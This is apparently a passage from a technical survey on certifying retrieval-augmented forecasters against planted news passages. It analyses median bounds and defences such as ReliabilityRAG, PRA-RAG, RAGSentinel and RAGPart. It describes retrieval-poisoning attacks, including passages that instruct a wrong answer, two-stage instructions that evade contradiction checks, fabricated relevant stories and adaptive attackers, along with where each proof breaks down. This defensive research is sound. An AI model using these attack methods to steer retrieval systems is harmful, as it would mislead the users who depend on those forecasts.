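Many users care more about a threshold than an exact probability. For example, a trader may buy only above 50%. For these users, the useful certificate is the largest number of planted forecasts that cannot move the median across the threshold.

Hammoudeh and Lowd derived this number for models that predict quantities such as house prices, where the attacker adds or removes training examples. One version of their method trains a separate model on each part of the data, as Levine and Feizi do, but reports the median of the T predictions instead of taking a vote.

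To certify that the median stays at or below a threshold ξ, let |V_l| be the number of predictions at or below ξ. If T is odd, the median stays there as long as at least ⌈T/2⌉ predictions do. Each replacement can remove at most one of them, so the median withstands

R = |V_l| − ⌈T/2⌉

replacements. The bound is exact, because an attacker with one more replacement can push the median above ξ.

In the example, eight of the nine forecasts are below the threshold of 0.5 and ⌈9/2⌉ is 5, so R is 3. This matches the table of intervals, where the median can't exceed 0.30 with three replacements but can reach 0.60 with four. The intervals give the range of the forecast for a chosen number of replacements, and the formula works backwards from a chosen edge of that range to the number of replacements.

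The calculation is a vote between "at most ξ" and "above ξ", and the nine forecasts split eight to one. Levine and Feizi's rule for votes takes half the difference between the two counts, rounded down, which is also 3. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two methods always give the same number for a two-way vote with an odd number of models. They call this a reduction from regression to classification, and it lets them apply existing proofs about votes to numerical predictions.

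For a range, the certificate is the smaller of the results for the upper and lower limits. Suppose the forecast has to stay between 0.10 and 0.25. Seven of the nine forecasts are at most 0.25 and seven are at least 0.10, so each limit holds for up to two replacements, and so does the range. With nine forecasts, R can't exceed 4, even if all nine agree.

#### When the length of the list can change

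A forecaster may keep every article that passes a relevance test, so a planted article can join the list without pushing anything out. For this case, Hammoudeh and Lowd allow values to come and go and count each addition or removal as one change. The median then withstands at least

R = 2|V_l| − T − 1

changes, which is 6 in the example. The number is about twice as large because a replacement combines a removal and an addition.

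This formula can be too low by one, as it is in the example. After seven additions of 1, there are sixteen forecasts, and the middle two are 0.30 and 0.60. Their average is 0.45, still below the threshold. An eighth addition makes 0.60 the middle forecast.

Lu and Zhang tested a defence of this kind. It makes one forecast from each article that passes the filter and one without any article, then takes the median. With five planted articles there were about seven forecasts. The attacker has a majority of these, so no bound on the median applies.

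#### Retrieved examples as votes

Another method that Hammoudeh and Lowd analyse is even closer to retrieval. It predicts the price of a house, for example, by taking the median price of a fixed number of the most similar houses in the training data. An added house can enter this group only by pushing another out, just as an added passage does in retrieval.

On a set of about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, this method guaranteed that 30% of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the actual price even if up to 4% of the training set, about 100 examples, were corrupted. Withstanding that many corrupted examples requires a long list of neighbours. A forecaster with nine passages can't withstand more than four planted ones, however many articles are in the archive.

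### Median smoothing

A related certificate applies to small changes spread over the whole input. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Detection as Regression* for systems that draw boxes around objects in images. Their method, median smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of each box coordinate.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the square root of the sum of the attacker's squared pixel changes is less than ε. The median then stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the clean outputs, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, these are about the 31st and 69th percentiles. As with planted forecasts, the interval is narrow when the outputs near the middle are close together.

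Chiang and colleagues chose the median because their bound for the mean depends on the full range of possible outputs, which is large for box coordinates. Their guarantee doesn't cover planted passages because it assumes the attacker makes a small change to every part of the input, whereas an attacker who plants passages can change a few texts without limit.

In later work on random noise, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) centre their guarantee on the smoothed model's own prediction, so a user can calculate it without knowing the right answer. They point out that an earlier method, α-smoothing, measures stability around the original model's output, even though the smoothed model is the one in use.

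### Checking a live forecast

The median of isolated forecasts allows a similar check. The intervals in the table are computed from clean forecasts, which a running system doesn't have. But if an attacker produced the observed list by replacing at most k′ values in the clean one, then replacing at most k′ values in the observed list would restore the clean one. The same formula, applied to the observed list, therefore gives an interval that contains the clean median.

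Let z(1), …, z(k) be the observed forecasts in increasing order, with k = 2h + 1. If k′ ≤ h, the clean median lies between z(h+1−k′) and z(h+1+k′). This derivation does not require a reference answer or a list of passages known to be clean.

Suppose an attacker replaces the 0.05 in the example with 1. The observed forecasts are then 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, and their median is 0.20. For k′ = 1, the check gives an interval from 0.15 to 0.22, which contains the clean median of 0.15. A system could report 0.20 together with this interval. Seven of the nine observed forecasts are below 0.5, and five are enough to put the median below 0.5, so the system could also report that the clean forecast was below 0.5 unless more than two passages were planted.

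The interval contains the forecast that the system would have given without the attack, but not every forecast that a different attack could have produced. Those lie up to 2k′ places from the middle of the observed list, a range of 0.12 to 0.30 in this case. Both intervals depend on the choice of k′, and one can't tell from the forecasts how many passages an attacker planted.

### What voids the bound

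The proof for the median counts replaced forecasts. It fails if one planted passage can change several forecasts at once, or if its text can reach the output without going through the median. Many forecasting systems have such routes:

- **Shared summaries.** Summarising each article in a separate prompt keeps the forecasts isolated. If one prompt summarises several articles together, planted text in one of them can change what the summary says about the others. Every forecast that uses the summary may then change.
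- **Searches that depend on earlier results.** Separate forecasts can't undo a planted passage's influence on the search itself. In the version of the AIA Forecaster that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt, each agent makes up to six searches, so a planted passage in the first can affect the next five.
- **A supervisor that reads everything.** In the same system, the supervisor replaces the agents' mean with its own forecast when its confidence is high. Planted text can affect both the number and the confidence, so this forecast would have no bound even if the agents were fully isolated.
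- **Several passages from one article.** If one article supplies three of the nine passages, the median in the example can move between 0.08 and 0.30 instead of 0.12 and 0.20. A limit per article requires the system to put all the passages from an article into the same prompt, or to count each one towards k′.

The system could still let a supervisor choose any forecast between z(h+1−k′) and z(h+1+k′). The result would stay within 2k′ places of the middle of the clean list, provided that 2k′ ≤ h. In the example with one planted passage, it would lie between 0.10 and 0.22. This follows from the bounds above but has not been tested on a real forecaster.

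The median's bound can still hold when sources overlap. If each planted source can affect at most d forecasts, the bound holds with dk′ in place of k′. One article copied into three of nine forecasts therefore weakens the bound as much as three unrelated ones. If it reaches all nine, no bound remains. A mean has the same problem. The Grok system that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt averages eight runs, so one run can move the result by at most 0.125, but an article that reaches all eight can move it by up to 1.

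Multiplying by d can overstate the damage, because the forecasts that different sources affect may overlap. Hammoudeh and Lowd studied the equivalent problem for models with shared training data. They prove that finding the exact limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice they use an optimisation program with a time limit, which can still return a valid but conservative limit on the damage.

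The live check also fails if the system groups passages by rank, because one added passage can then change every group and every forecast. If the system instead assigned each passage to a group by its content, each planted passage would change at most two groups, the one it joins and the one that loses the passage it pushed out.

With partitioned retrieval, a planted passage changes only one forecast, because it can push out only passages from its own part of the archive. Later methods give some passages more weight than others, so the weighted median is found by adding up weights instead of counting places among the sorted forecasts.

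### Passages that give no forecast

When a passage has no bearing on the question, the model should abstain. The system can then drop that passage from the list or use a no-retrieval forecast in its place, which the model makes from the question alone. These two choices give very different protection against a planted passage.

Suppose a system forecasts 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 from three of nine passages and abstains on the other six. If it drops the abstentions, the median of the remaining three forecasts is 0.15. One altered passage can move the median anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, and two can move it to any value from 0 to 1.

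A planted passage can also add a forecast where a benign passage led to an abstention, or remove one by leading to an abstention. In the example, either change could raise the median to 0.375. Replacing 0.10 with 1 is still the worst case, so a bound based on replacements covers additions and removals too. A system that reports the bound has to use the number of forecasts left after abstentions.

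Suppose the no-retrieval forecast is 0.25 and the system uses it in all six empty places. The median is then 0.25. One or two replacements can't move the median, three can lower it no further than 0.15, and four keep it between 0.10 and 0.60. Planted text can't change the no-retrieval forecast, because the prompt for that forecast contains no passages.

The disadvantage is that the three useful passages no longer affect the forecast. Whenever more than half the passages lead to abstentions, the median equals the no-retrieval forecast, regardless of the rest. The system is then very hard to manipulate, but it ignores the news it retrieved, including genuine reports that would have changed the forecast. Reading passages separately already reduces accuracy, and counting abstentions as the no-retrieval forecast can reduce it further.

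Lu and Zhang add one forecast made without retrieval to each list. This benign value protects the median when few articles survive the filter, but not when most of the values in the list come from planted passages. In the example, adding a forecast of 0.25 to the other three gives a median of 0.20, so the useful passages still affect the result.

### What sampling adds

Like the proofs for text answers, these bounds assume that the forecast from a clean passage is fixed. If the model samples its answers, the same prompt can give 0.12 on one run and 0.20 on the next. The bounds still hold for a single run if the forecasts from clean passages are the same with and without the attack. They don't limit the difference between an attacked run and a separate run without the attack, because sampling may also have changed the forecasts from clean passages.

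Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice without an attack, changing only the random seed. The forecasts moved by 0.06 on average, and 12% switched to favoring the other outcome, although each forecast was already a median of five samples. A researcher therefore needs repeated runs without an attack before attributing a small shift to a planted article. The system put all its articles into one prompt, so these figures don't measure the noise in forecasts made from each passage separately.

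A designer who wants to keep sampling instead of using greedy decoding can sample each prompt several times, take the median for each prompt, and take the median of those medians. The bound then refers to the typical forecast for each passage, which the samples only estimate.

Chiang and colleagues handle the same problem with order statistics, the sampled values in sorted order. With five independent samples, the true median for a prompt lies between the lowest and highest sample with about 94% probability. For nine prompts, the chance that all nine ranges contain their true medians is about 56%. Taking ten samples per prompt raises that chance to about 98% but requires 90 model calls for one forecast.

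The system turns these ranges into an influence bound by calculating the lower limit from the low end of every prompt's range and the upper limit from the high end. The resulting interval is wider than one from fixed forecasts, and it holds with a stated probability instead of certainty.

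## Certificates that use source rank, embeddings or random subsets

The median gives every passage the same weight and uses only its forecast. Four later schemes use other information, such as a passage's rank in the search results or how similar its content is to that of the other passages. Their proofs cover which passages reach the model, or how far a numerical representation of them can move. In each scheme, the model then produces its answer from the selected material in one step, and the proofs don't cover that step.

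### Keeping the passages that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that counting keywords throws away most of the information in a long answer. Their system uses separate answers only to decide which passages to trust:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that lead to "I don't know".
2. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. A pair counts as contradictory at 0.5 or above.
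3. The system looks for the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other. In graph theory this is a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the full text of the chosen passages in one prompt and writes the final answer.

Suppose the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, benign answers never contradict one another, and every planted answer contradicts every benign one. If k′ of the k passages are planted and k′ is less than k/2, the system selects exactly the benign passages. These form a consistent set of k − k′ passages, while any consistent set that includes a planted passage must exclude all the benign ones and so has at most k′ members.

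The main theorem allows for mistakes. Let b = k − k′ be the number of benign passages. Shen and colleagues assume that k′ is at most k/5 and that the checker's errors are independent. For some constant μ below ½ and a small positive constant δ, the checker must wrongly flag a pair of benign answers with a probability below μ/b, and must miss a contradiction between a benign and a planted answer with a probability below

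((1 − μ)b − 1) / ((1 + δ)eb), where e ≈ 2.718.

The probability that a planted passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows. The theorem doesn't give the probability for a particular k.

With 15 passages, three of them planted, and μ = ¼, the condition allows the checker to wrongly flag up to about 2% of benign pairs and miss up to about 24% of real contradictions. With 80 benign passages, the limit on wrong flags falls to 0.3%. A checker with a fixed error rate therefore stops meeting the condition if the system retrieves enough passages, although the theorem needs k to be large. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures don't measure the same errors, but they suggest that wrongly flagging only 2% of benign pairs is optimistic.

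It is also doubtful that errors are independent when there is an attacker, because a wording that hides the contradiction from one benign answer will probably hide it from similar answers too. For small k, Shen and colleagues simulated random graphs with independent errors, using a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Planted passages almost never got into the chosen set until they made up about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty.

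In the tests with real models, the attacker replaced one of ten passages with a repeated instruction to give a wrong answer. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with an ordinary single prompt fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the planted passage ranked first, and to 41% when it ranked tenth. ReliabilityRAG scored 66% without an attack, 59.6% with the planted passage first and 65.4% with it tenth. On biographies without an attack, it scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 for the single prompt and 61 for keyword counting.

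In the searches behind these results, an average of only 19% to 31% of the passages for a question contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the dataset. In the theorem, k is the number of relevant passages. If three of ten retrieved passages are relevant and the attacker adds one, k is four and the limit of k/5 is 0.8, which is less than one planted passage.

Checking for contradictions works poorly for forecasts, because two honest articles can support 0.2 and 0.6, and a planted article that supports 0.45 may contradict neither. Shen and colleagues tested a comparable attack on a version of their system for longer lists. They planted text instructing the model to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was wrong. The planted passage was selected more often, but accuracy didn't fall because the model usually then chose A. Forecasts lack this protection, because a number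 that is only somewhat too high can still raise the final forecast.

A planted passage can also contain different instructions for the two stages, such as to answer A if it is the only document and B otherwise. The checker then receives only the harmless answer, A. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this attack, but consider it less practical because the attacker's message must eventually diverge from the benign passages. However, that divergence can first appear in the final prompt, after the check.

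### Drawing random subsets

Searching every subset becomes too slow with much more than 20 passages. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random contexts of two passages each, get an answer from each context, and apply the same contradiction test to the answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn, because each rank has 90% of the weight of the one above.

If planted passages hold a share w of the total weight, a context of two draws contains none of them with probability (1 − w)². For w = 0.1 this is 0.81, so about four of the 20 contexts contain planted text. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of more than half containing it is at most 2.1%. The guarantee for the whole system is the remaining 97.9% multiplied by the reliability of the rule that combines the answers, and the theorem assumes that reliability.

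In the paper's test with Mistral-7B on news questions with 50 passages, a planted passage ranked first still got into the final selection for 61.4% of the questions, compared with 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. One reason is that the system drops irrelevant passages, which increases the remaining passages' share of the weight. Once w exceeds about 0.29, fewer than half the contexts are clean on average and this guarantee no longer applies.

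The sampling method suits forecasts better if the system skips the final prompt and takes the median of the 20 context forecasts. If fewer than ten contexts contain planted text, the median lies within the range of the clean context forecasts. For w = 0.1, the binomial probability that ten or more contain planted text is about 0.2%. Taking the median would therefore bound the influence of planted text with a stated probability, and it would let the model read two passages together. Shen and colleagues did not test this variant.

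### A weighted median of forecasts

The median can also weight forecasts directly by source rank. The weighted median is the first forecast, going from lowest to highest, at which the running total of the weights is at least 0.5.

Suppose the planted passages hold a total weight w below 0.5. The attacker moves the weighted median furthest by setting all their forecasts to 0 or all to 1. Counting up from the lowest forecast, the benign weight needed to reach the median is 0.5 − w if the planted forecasts are 0, and 0.5 if they are 1. The weighted median therefore stays between the benign forecasts at which the running benign weight reaches 0.5 − w and 0.5.

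In an invented example, five forecasts listed by rank are 0.20, 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Adding the weights from the lowest forecast upward gives a running total of 0.15 at the forecast of 0.05, 0.35 at 0.10 and 0.65 at 0.20. The clean forecast is 0.20 because the total first passes 0.5 there. The table shows how far an attacker can move it by altering one passage.

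| Altered passage | Weight | Weighted median | Ordinary median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| Rank 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Rank 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Rank 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Rank 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

A planted passage at rank 5 can't move the weighted median, but one at rank 1 can more than double it. The three lowest-ranked passages hold only 0.45 of the weight, so the forecast stays between 0.20 and 0.45 even if all three are planted. With an ordinary median, three planted passages out of five could produce any forecast. But the top two passages hold 0.55 of the weight, so an attacker who plants both fully controls the weighted median. Two planted passages out of five wouldn't give an attacker full control of an ordinary median.

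Weights therefore help only if the attacker has trouble reaching the top ranks. If the attacker can choose any rank, equal weights maximize the number of planted passages the median is guaranteed to withstand. An added passage also changes the weights of the benign passages below it, and a certificate against added passages has to use the new weights. If a passage is added at rank 1 in the example, the other forecasts move down a place and the last drops out, which leaves an interval of 0.10 to 0.20.

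### Whether rank deserves trust

Attackers try to manipulate rank, but Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades, so getting a page to the very top is much harder than getting it onto the end of the list. They intend their defence to supplement the search engine's own, and accept that it is weaker when the search engine's defence fails. With 50 passages, the attack on the news questions succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. When the passage ranked first, the attack succeeded more often against their defence than against RobustRAG.

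The reply is strongest for a search engine that ranks pages partly by the reputation of their sources. But in their experiments, Shen and colleagues re-ranked Google's results with a model that scores how relevant each text is to the question, and an attacker can write a text to score well on relevance. The forecasting system of Halawi and colleagues also orders articles by a model's relevance ratings, so a fabricated report about the exact event in the question could easily come first.

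When search rank is a poor guide, Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals, such as citation counts and author reputation for academic papers. A news forecaster could assign weights to outlets in advance. An attacker would then gain little from a well-written article on a new website and would have to get a false story into a trusted outlet. The weighted median's bound holds for any such weights, but the designer has to judge how much weight an attacker could obtain.

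### Finding the centre of the embeddings

The next two schemes compare passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Similar texts usually get similar numbers. An embedding can be treated as a point or a direction in a space with many dimensions. If most of the passages are benign, the benign ones should form a cluster, with the planted ones outside it.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cluster among combinations of passages. With eight passages, there are 56 combinations of three. The system joins the three embeddings in each combination into one long vector and measures the angle between each pair of vectors. It then chooses the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the combinations. It averages the embeddings of the three chosen passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and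 feeds the average to the model. For models that accept only text, it first converts the average back into words.

The certificate requires more than half the combinations to be free of planted text. One planted passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. The proof relies on the fact that any two majorities overlap. Let R be a radius large enough that the ball around the clean choice still contains a majority of combinations after any allowed attack. The ball around the attacked choice also contains a majority, and its radius is at most R. The two balls therefore share at least one combination, so the angle between their centres is at most 2R. Finding the exact centre is slow, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation with a limit of three times an estimated radius.

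The reported limits are wide. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, with one planted passage among eight, the average certified angle was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, it was 2.34 radians, or 134 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, and the largest possible angle is 180 degrees. A limit of 134 degrees therefore allows the attacked choice to have a very different meaning from the clean one.

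The defence worked much better in tests than these limits imply. On Natural Questions, one attack made Mistral-7B with an ordinary prompt give the attacker's answer 46% of the time and cut its accuracy from 61% to 26%. With PRA-RAG, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 62%, about the same as without an attack.

The proof doesn't fully establish that the answer is safe. It limits the angle between the chosen combinations, but not the effect of the averaging that follows. To conclude that the chosen combination contains no planted text, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that every combination with a planted passage lies outside the clean cluster by some margin. When there are more than 200 combinations, the system examines a random sample, and they prove only that this sample is unlikely to overestimate the radius. A safety guarantee requires that the sample not underestimate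 the radius, which they acknowledge sampling alone can't establish.

In one of their tests, four of the 20 passages were planted, so only 560 of the 1,140 combinations of three passages, slightly less than half, contained no planted passage. The certified angles reported for that test therefore do not meet the condition of the proof, even though few attacks succeeded.

### Measuring each passage's effect on an encoder

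*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) chooses passages by their effect on a separate model, the encoder. The encoder processes the question alone, then with each passage, and the difference between the two internal states represents what the passage adds. The system keeps the components that respond most, limits unusually large differences, and subtracts the average to remove the topic shared by all the passages.

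The system then finds the geometric median of the remaining vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For numbers on a line, this is the ordinary median. Each passage gets a score that combines its angle from this point with its distance from its nearest neighbours. The system keeps passages whose scores fall within a limit that depends on the spread of the scores, but never more than half of the list. It gives the passages it keeps to the answering model in one prompt.

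The theorem guarantees that the selection contains exactly half the retrieved passages, rounded up, and that all the selected passages are benign. It assumes that fewer than half the retrieved passages are planted, that the benign vectors are close together, and that every planted vector points in a clearly different direction from every benign one. It also requires the gap between the scores to be large enough to satisfy an inequality. The proof does not involve the answering model.

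One of these conditions requires that, with one planted passage among ten, the average benign vector be more than 1.25 times as long as the greatest distance between any two benign vectors. Because the system subtracts the overall average, all ten vectors add up to zero, so the planted vector is exactly nine times as long as the average benign vector. The planted vector must therefore be more than 11 times as long as the greatest distance between benign vectors. Benign articles that report different facts about an event may well be too far apart to meet this condition. If nothing is planted, the average benign vector is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

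Quan and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted passage among ten. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the system reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 9% and raised accuracy under attack from 38% to 63%. Without an attack, accuracy on Microsoft's MS MARCO questions stayed at 82% for Mistral-7B but fell from 86% to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also tested attackers who knew every step of the method, and these attackers succeeded only slightly more often. But they could not query the encoder. An attacker with a copy of it could search for a false text whose vector lies among the benign ones. Finding one would break the assumption that the vectors of false and benign texts are separate.

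### Splitting documents before retrieval

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep planted documents off the retrieved list. RAGPart cuts every document in the archive into fragments, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings for every combination of a set number of fragments, such as three out of five. Each combination produces its own search ranking, and the system returns the documents that appear among the top results most often.

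The method resembles Levine and Feizi's, but it splits each document instead of dividing the archive into parts. If a document has five fragments and two are planted, nine of the ten combinations of three contain planted text, but only three contain both planted fragments. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a single planted fragment harmless and that the clean rankings agree. If so, only those three combinations can favour the document, and a majority vote excludes it. They prove neither assumption, and they note that the original guarantee for votes is lost when the system returns several documents instead of one.

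They tested RAGPart on irrelevant documents to which an attacker had added text to make them appear in search results. Across two question sets and four retrievers, it reduced the share of searches that returned a planted document. It also worked when the attacker pasted the question into the document, an attack that a filter for unnatural text failed to detect. Their other defence, RAGMask, has no certificate. It hides short stretches of a document and deletes those that contribute too much to the document's match with the question.

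Neither defence can stop a document that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Berlin is the capital of France, which any good retriever should return for a question about France's capital. A good retriever should also return a fake news story about the event in a forecasting question. The attacker writes the whole story, so every fragment of it is planted and the condition for the vote can't hold.

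### From selected passages to a forecast

None of the four certificates limits the model's final probability. Suppose one context contains "The commission will now approve the merger" and another contains "The commission will not approve the merger". They differ by one letter, and their embeddings may be very close, but a sensible forecaster might give 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A small limit on the distance between embeddings doesn't tightly limit how far the forecast can move unless someone also proves that the model's answer changes slowly with the embedding.

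| Method | What the proof limits | Conditions for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | The chance that a planted passage is selected | At most k/5 planted; few, independent checking errors |
| PRA-RAG | The angle between chosen embeddings | Most combinations contain no planted passage |
| RAGSentinel | Which passages the model reads | Benign vectors close together, planted ones far away |
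| RAGPart | Whether a planted document is retrieved | Few planted fragments, each harmless alone |
| Weighted median | The forecast | Planted passages hold less than half the weight |

Even a guarantee that all selected passages are benign leaves the attacker some influence, because planted text can affect which benign passages are selected. RAGSentinel chooses five passages from ten. If nine are benign, the theorem permits any of the 126 possible all-benign selections, some of which may leave out the one report that settles the question. The forecast could therefore change a lot even though the model reads nothing the attacker wrote.

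A researcher could turn such a guarantee into an influence bound by running the final prompt on every selection the guarantee allows and recording the lowest and highest forecasts. RAGSentinel would need 126 runs if the passages always appeared in a fixed order. With a perfect checker, ReliabilityRAG keeps all the benign passages, so an attacker who alters one of ten passages can produce only ten contexts. Ten runs would give the exact range, and the model could still read nine passages together. The range would be valid only if the selection theorem's conditions held.

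### Adding noise to the forecast

Differential privacy is another way to limit the effect of one planted passage, provided each passage has its own prompt. A procedure is differentially private if replacing one item in its input changes the probability of any output, or set of outputs, by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

One passage can move the mean of k forecasts by at most 1/k, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/(kε) and then clipping the result to between 0 and 1 makes the mean differentially private. One planted passage can then multiply the published forecast's average over the noise, or its probability of falling in any given range, by at most e^ε. With ten passages and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 0.2 and the factor is about 1.65. One planted passage can therefore raise an average forecast of 0.20 to at most 0.33, and a 4% chance of publishing a forecast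 above 0.5 to at most 6.6%. For k′ planted passages the factor becomes e^(k′ε), which is about 4.5 for three.

The noise in this example has a scale of 0.2 and can worsen the expected Brier score by up to 0.08. With 100 passages, it adds at most 0.0008 to the score. The mean is bounded even without noise, so the noise is useful mainly for limiting the chance that one passage pushes the forecast across a threshold.

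Adding noise to a median is harder, because changing one forecast can move the median from 0 to 1 in the worst case. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) bases the amount of noise on how stable the result is for the actual data and for similar data. A median of closely grouped forecasts then needs less noise than one that falls between two distant groups.

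## What is lost when evidence is not read together

Limiting how far a planted passage can move a forecast doesn't make the forecast accurate. A model that reads one passage at a time can't connect what two passages report, and no rule for combining the separate forecasts can fully make up for that. Statisticians and economists have studied the same problem for decades in research on combining expert judgments.

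### The same numbers can call for different forecasts

Suppose the probability of an event is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, before a forecaster reads any passages. Five passages each report a different piece of evidence that doubles the odds. The pieces are independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew the outcome could not use one passage to predict what the others contain. A forecaster who reads one passage arrives at odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. A forecaster who reads all five multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and arrives at 8 to 1, or 0.89.

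The median, mean and trimmed mean of five separate forecasts of 0.33 are all 0.33, because none of them can lie outside the range of the forecasts. Reporting q when the right probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. Here that adds 0.31, raising the expected score from 0.10 to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

If the five passages are instead reprints of one wire story, they are only one piece of evidence. The right forecast is then 0.33, and multiplying the odds five times would add the same 0.31 to the expected score. All five separate forecasts are 0.33 in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies. Someone who considered the two cases equally likely would do best to report 0.61, halfway between the two right forecasts, but the median of the separate forecasts is 0.33 either way.

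*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that a coin drawn at random is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip come up heads and correctly answers 2/3. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Neyman (2024) describes the same problem with medical tests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who tests positive on both and treats the results as independent will overestimate the chance of disease.

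*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that how well a rule can combine forecasts depends on what its designer can assume about the evidence. The paper measures a rule by its regret, which is its expected squared error minus that of an ideal forecaster who knows exactly how the pieces of evidence are related. For two forecasters with independent evidence, the paper's formula keeps the regret below 0.0226 in the worst case found. If the evidence may be related in any way, the rule with the lowest worst-case regret, 0.25, ignores both forecasts and always answers 0.5.

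### Passages that matter only in combination

Suppose the question is whether a country's fuel tax will rise on 1 July, and the probability without any news is 0.3. According to one passage, the tax rises automatically if the average petrol price in May is below 1.60 a litre. According to another, that average was 1.55. Someone who reads only one passage is missing either the price or the rule, so they stay at about 0.3. Someone who reads both would answer close to 1.

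This loss is worse than the loss of independent evidence. The five forecasts of 0.33 differ from the prior of 0.2 (the probability before reading), so someone who knew that the passages were independent could calculate the answer of 0.89 from them. The two forecasts on the fuel tax are the same as if neither passage existed, so no formula can recover the answer from them.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a general definition in which pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number alone shows whether they are. Whether signals are substitutes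 or complements depends on the decision as well as on the signals themselves, and Chen and Waggoner found no general class of useful signals that are substitutes in every decision.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) measures the value of a set of signals by how much it reduces the expected squared error below that of the prior. In its simplest example of complements, two experts each receive a random bit and forecast whether the bits differ. Seeing one bit doesn't help, so both experts always answer 0.5 and each bit alone has a value of zero. Seeing both bits settles the question, so together they have a value of 0.25, which is the prior's entire expected squared error. Because of cases like this, no rule for combining the experts' forecasts can guarantee any improvement on the prior unless its designer can rule out complements.

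Neyman and Roughgarden prove guarantees under a strict version of the substitutes condition. Under this condition, announcing any one signal to everyone never makes it harder for one group of experts to predict another group's forecast. For five experts, the mean of the forecasts achieves at least 34% of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. These figures describe the worst case, and the typical loss may be much smaller. Neyman and Roughgarden prove no comparable guarantee for the median.

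### Real news meets the same limit

The median limits the influence of any single passage, whether its report is true or false. Suppose eight of nine passages were written before a minister resigned, and the forecasts made from them put the probability that the government will fall between 0.15 and 0.25. The ninth passage reports the resignation, and the forecast made from it is 0.95. The median stays between 0.15 and 0.25, as it would if an attacker had invented the resignation. It fully reflects the news only when at least five of the nine passages report it.

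When most passages are uninformative, their forecasts stay near the prior and block the influence of both planted text and real news. Abstentions have the same effect if the system counts them as no-retrieval forecasts. How often this matters depends on how quickly new reports fill the search results, which only tests on forecasting systems can show.

### Extremising the median

A common correction for unused information is extremising, which moves the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

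t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.69.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremising combined forecasts, which means moving them away from 0.5. One applies only to the mean. When the right answer is 0.9, a forecaster can be too high by at most 0.1 but too low by as much as 0.9, so errors tend to pull the mean towards 0.5. The median largely avoids this effect, and they were puzzled to find that extremising improved it too. Their explanation is that each forecaster lacks some of the evidence. A careful forecaster who knows this stays closer to 0.5, and so does the median of many such forecasts. If everyone says 0.6 for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

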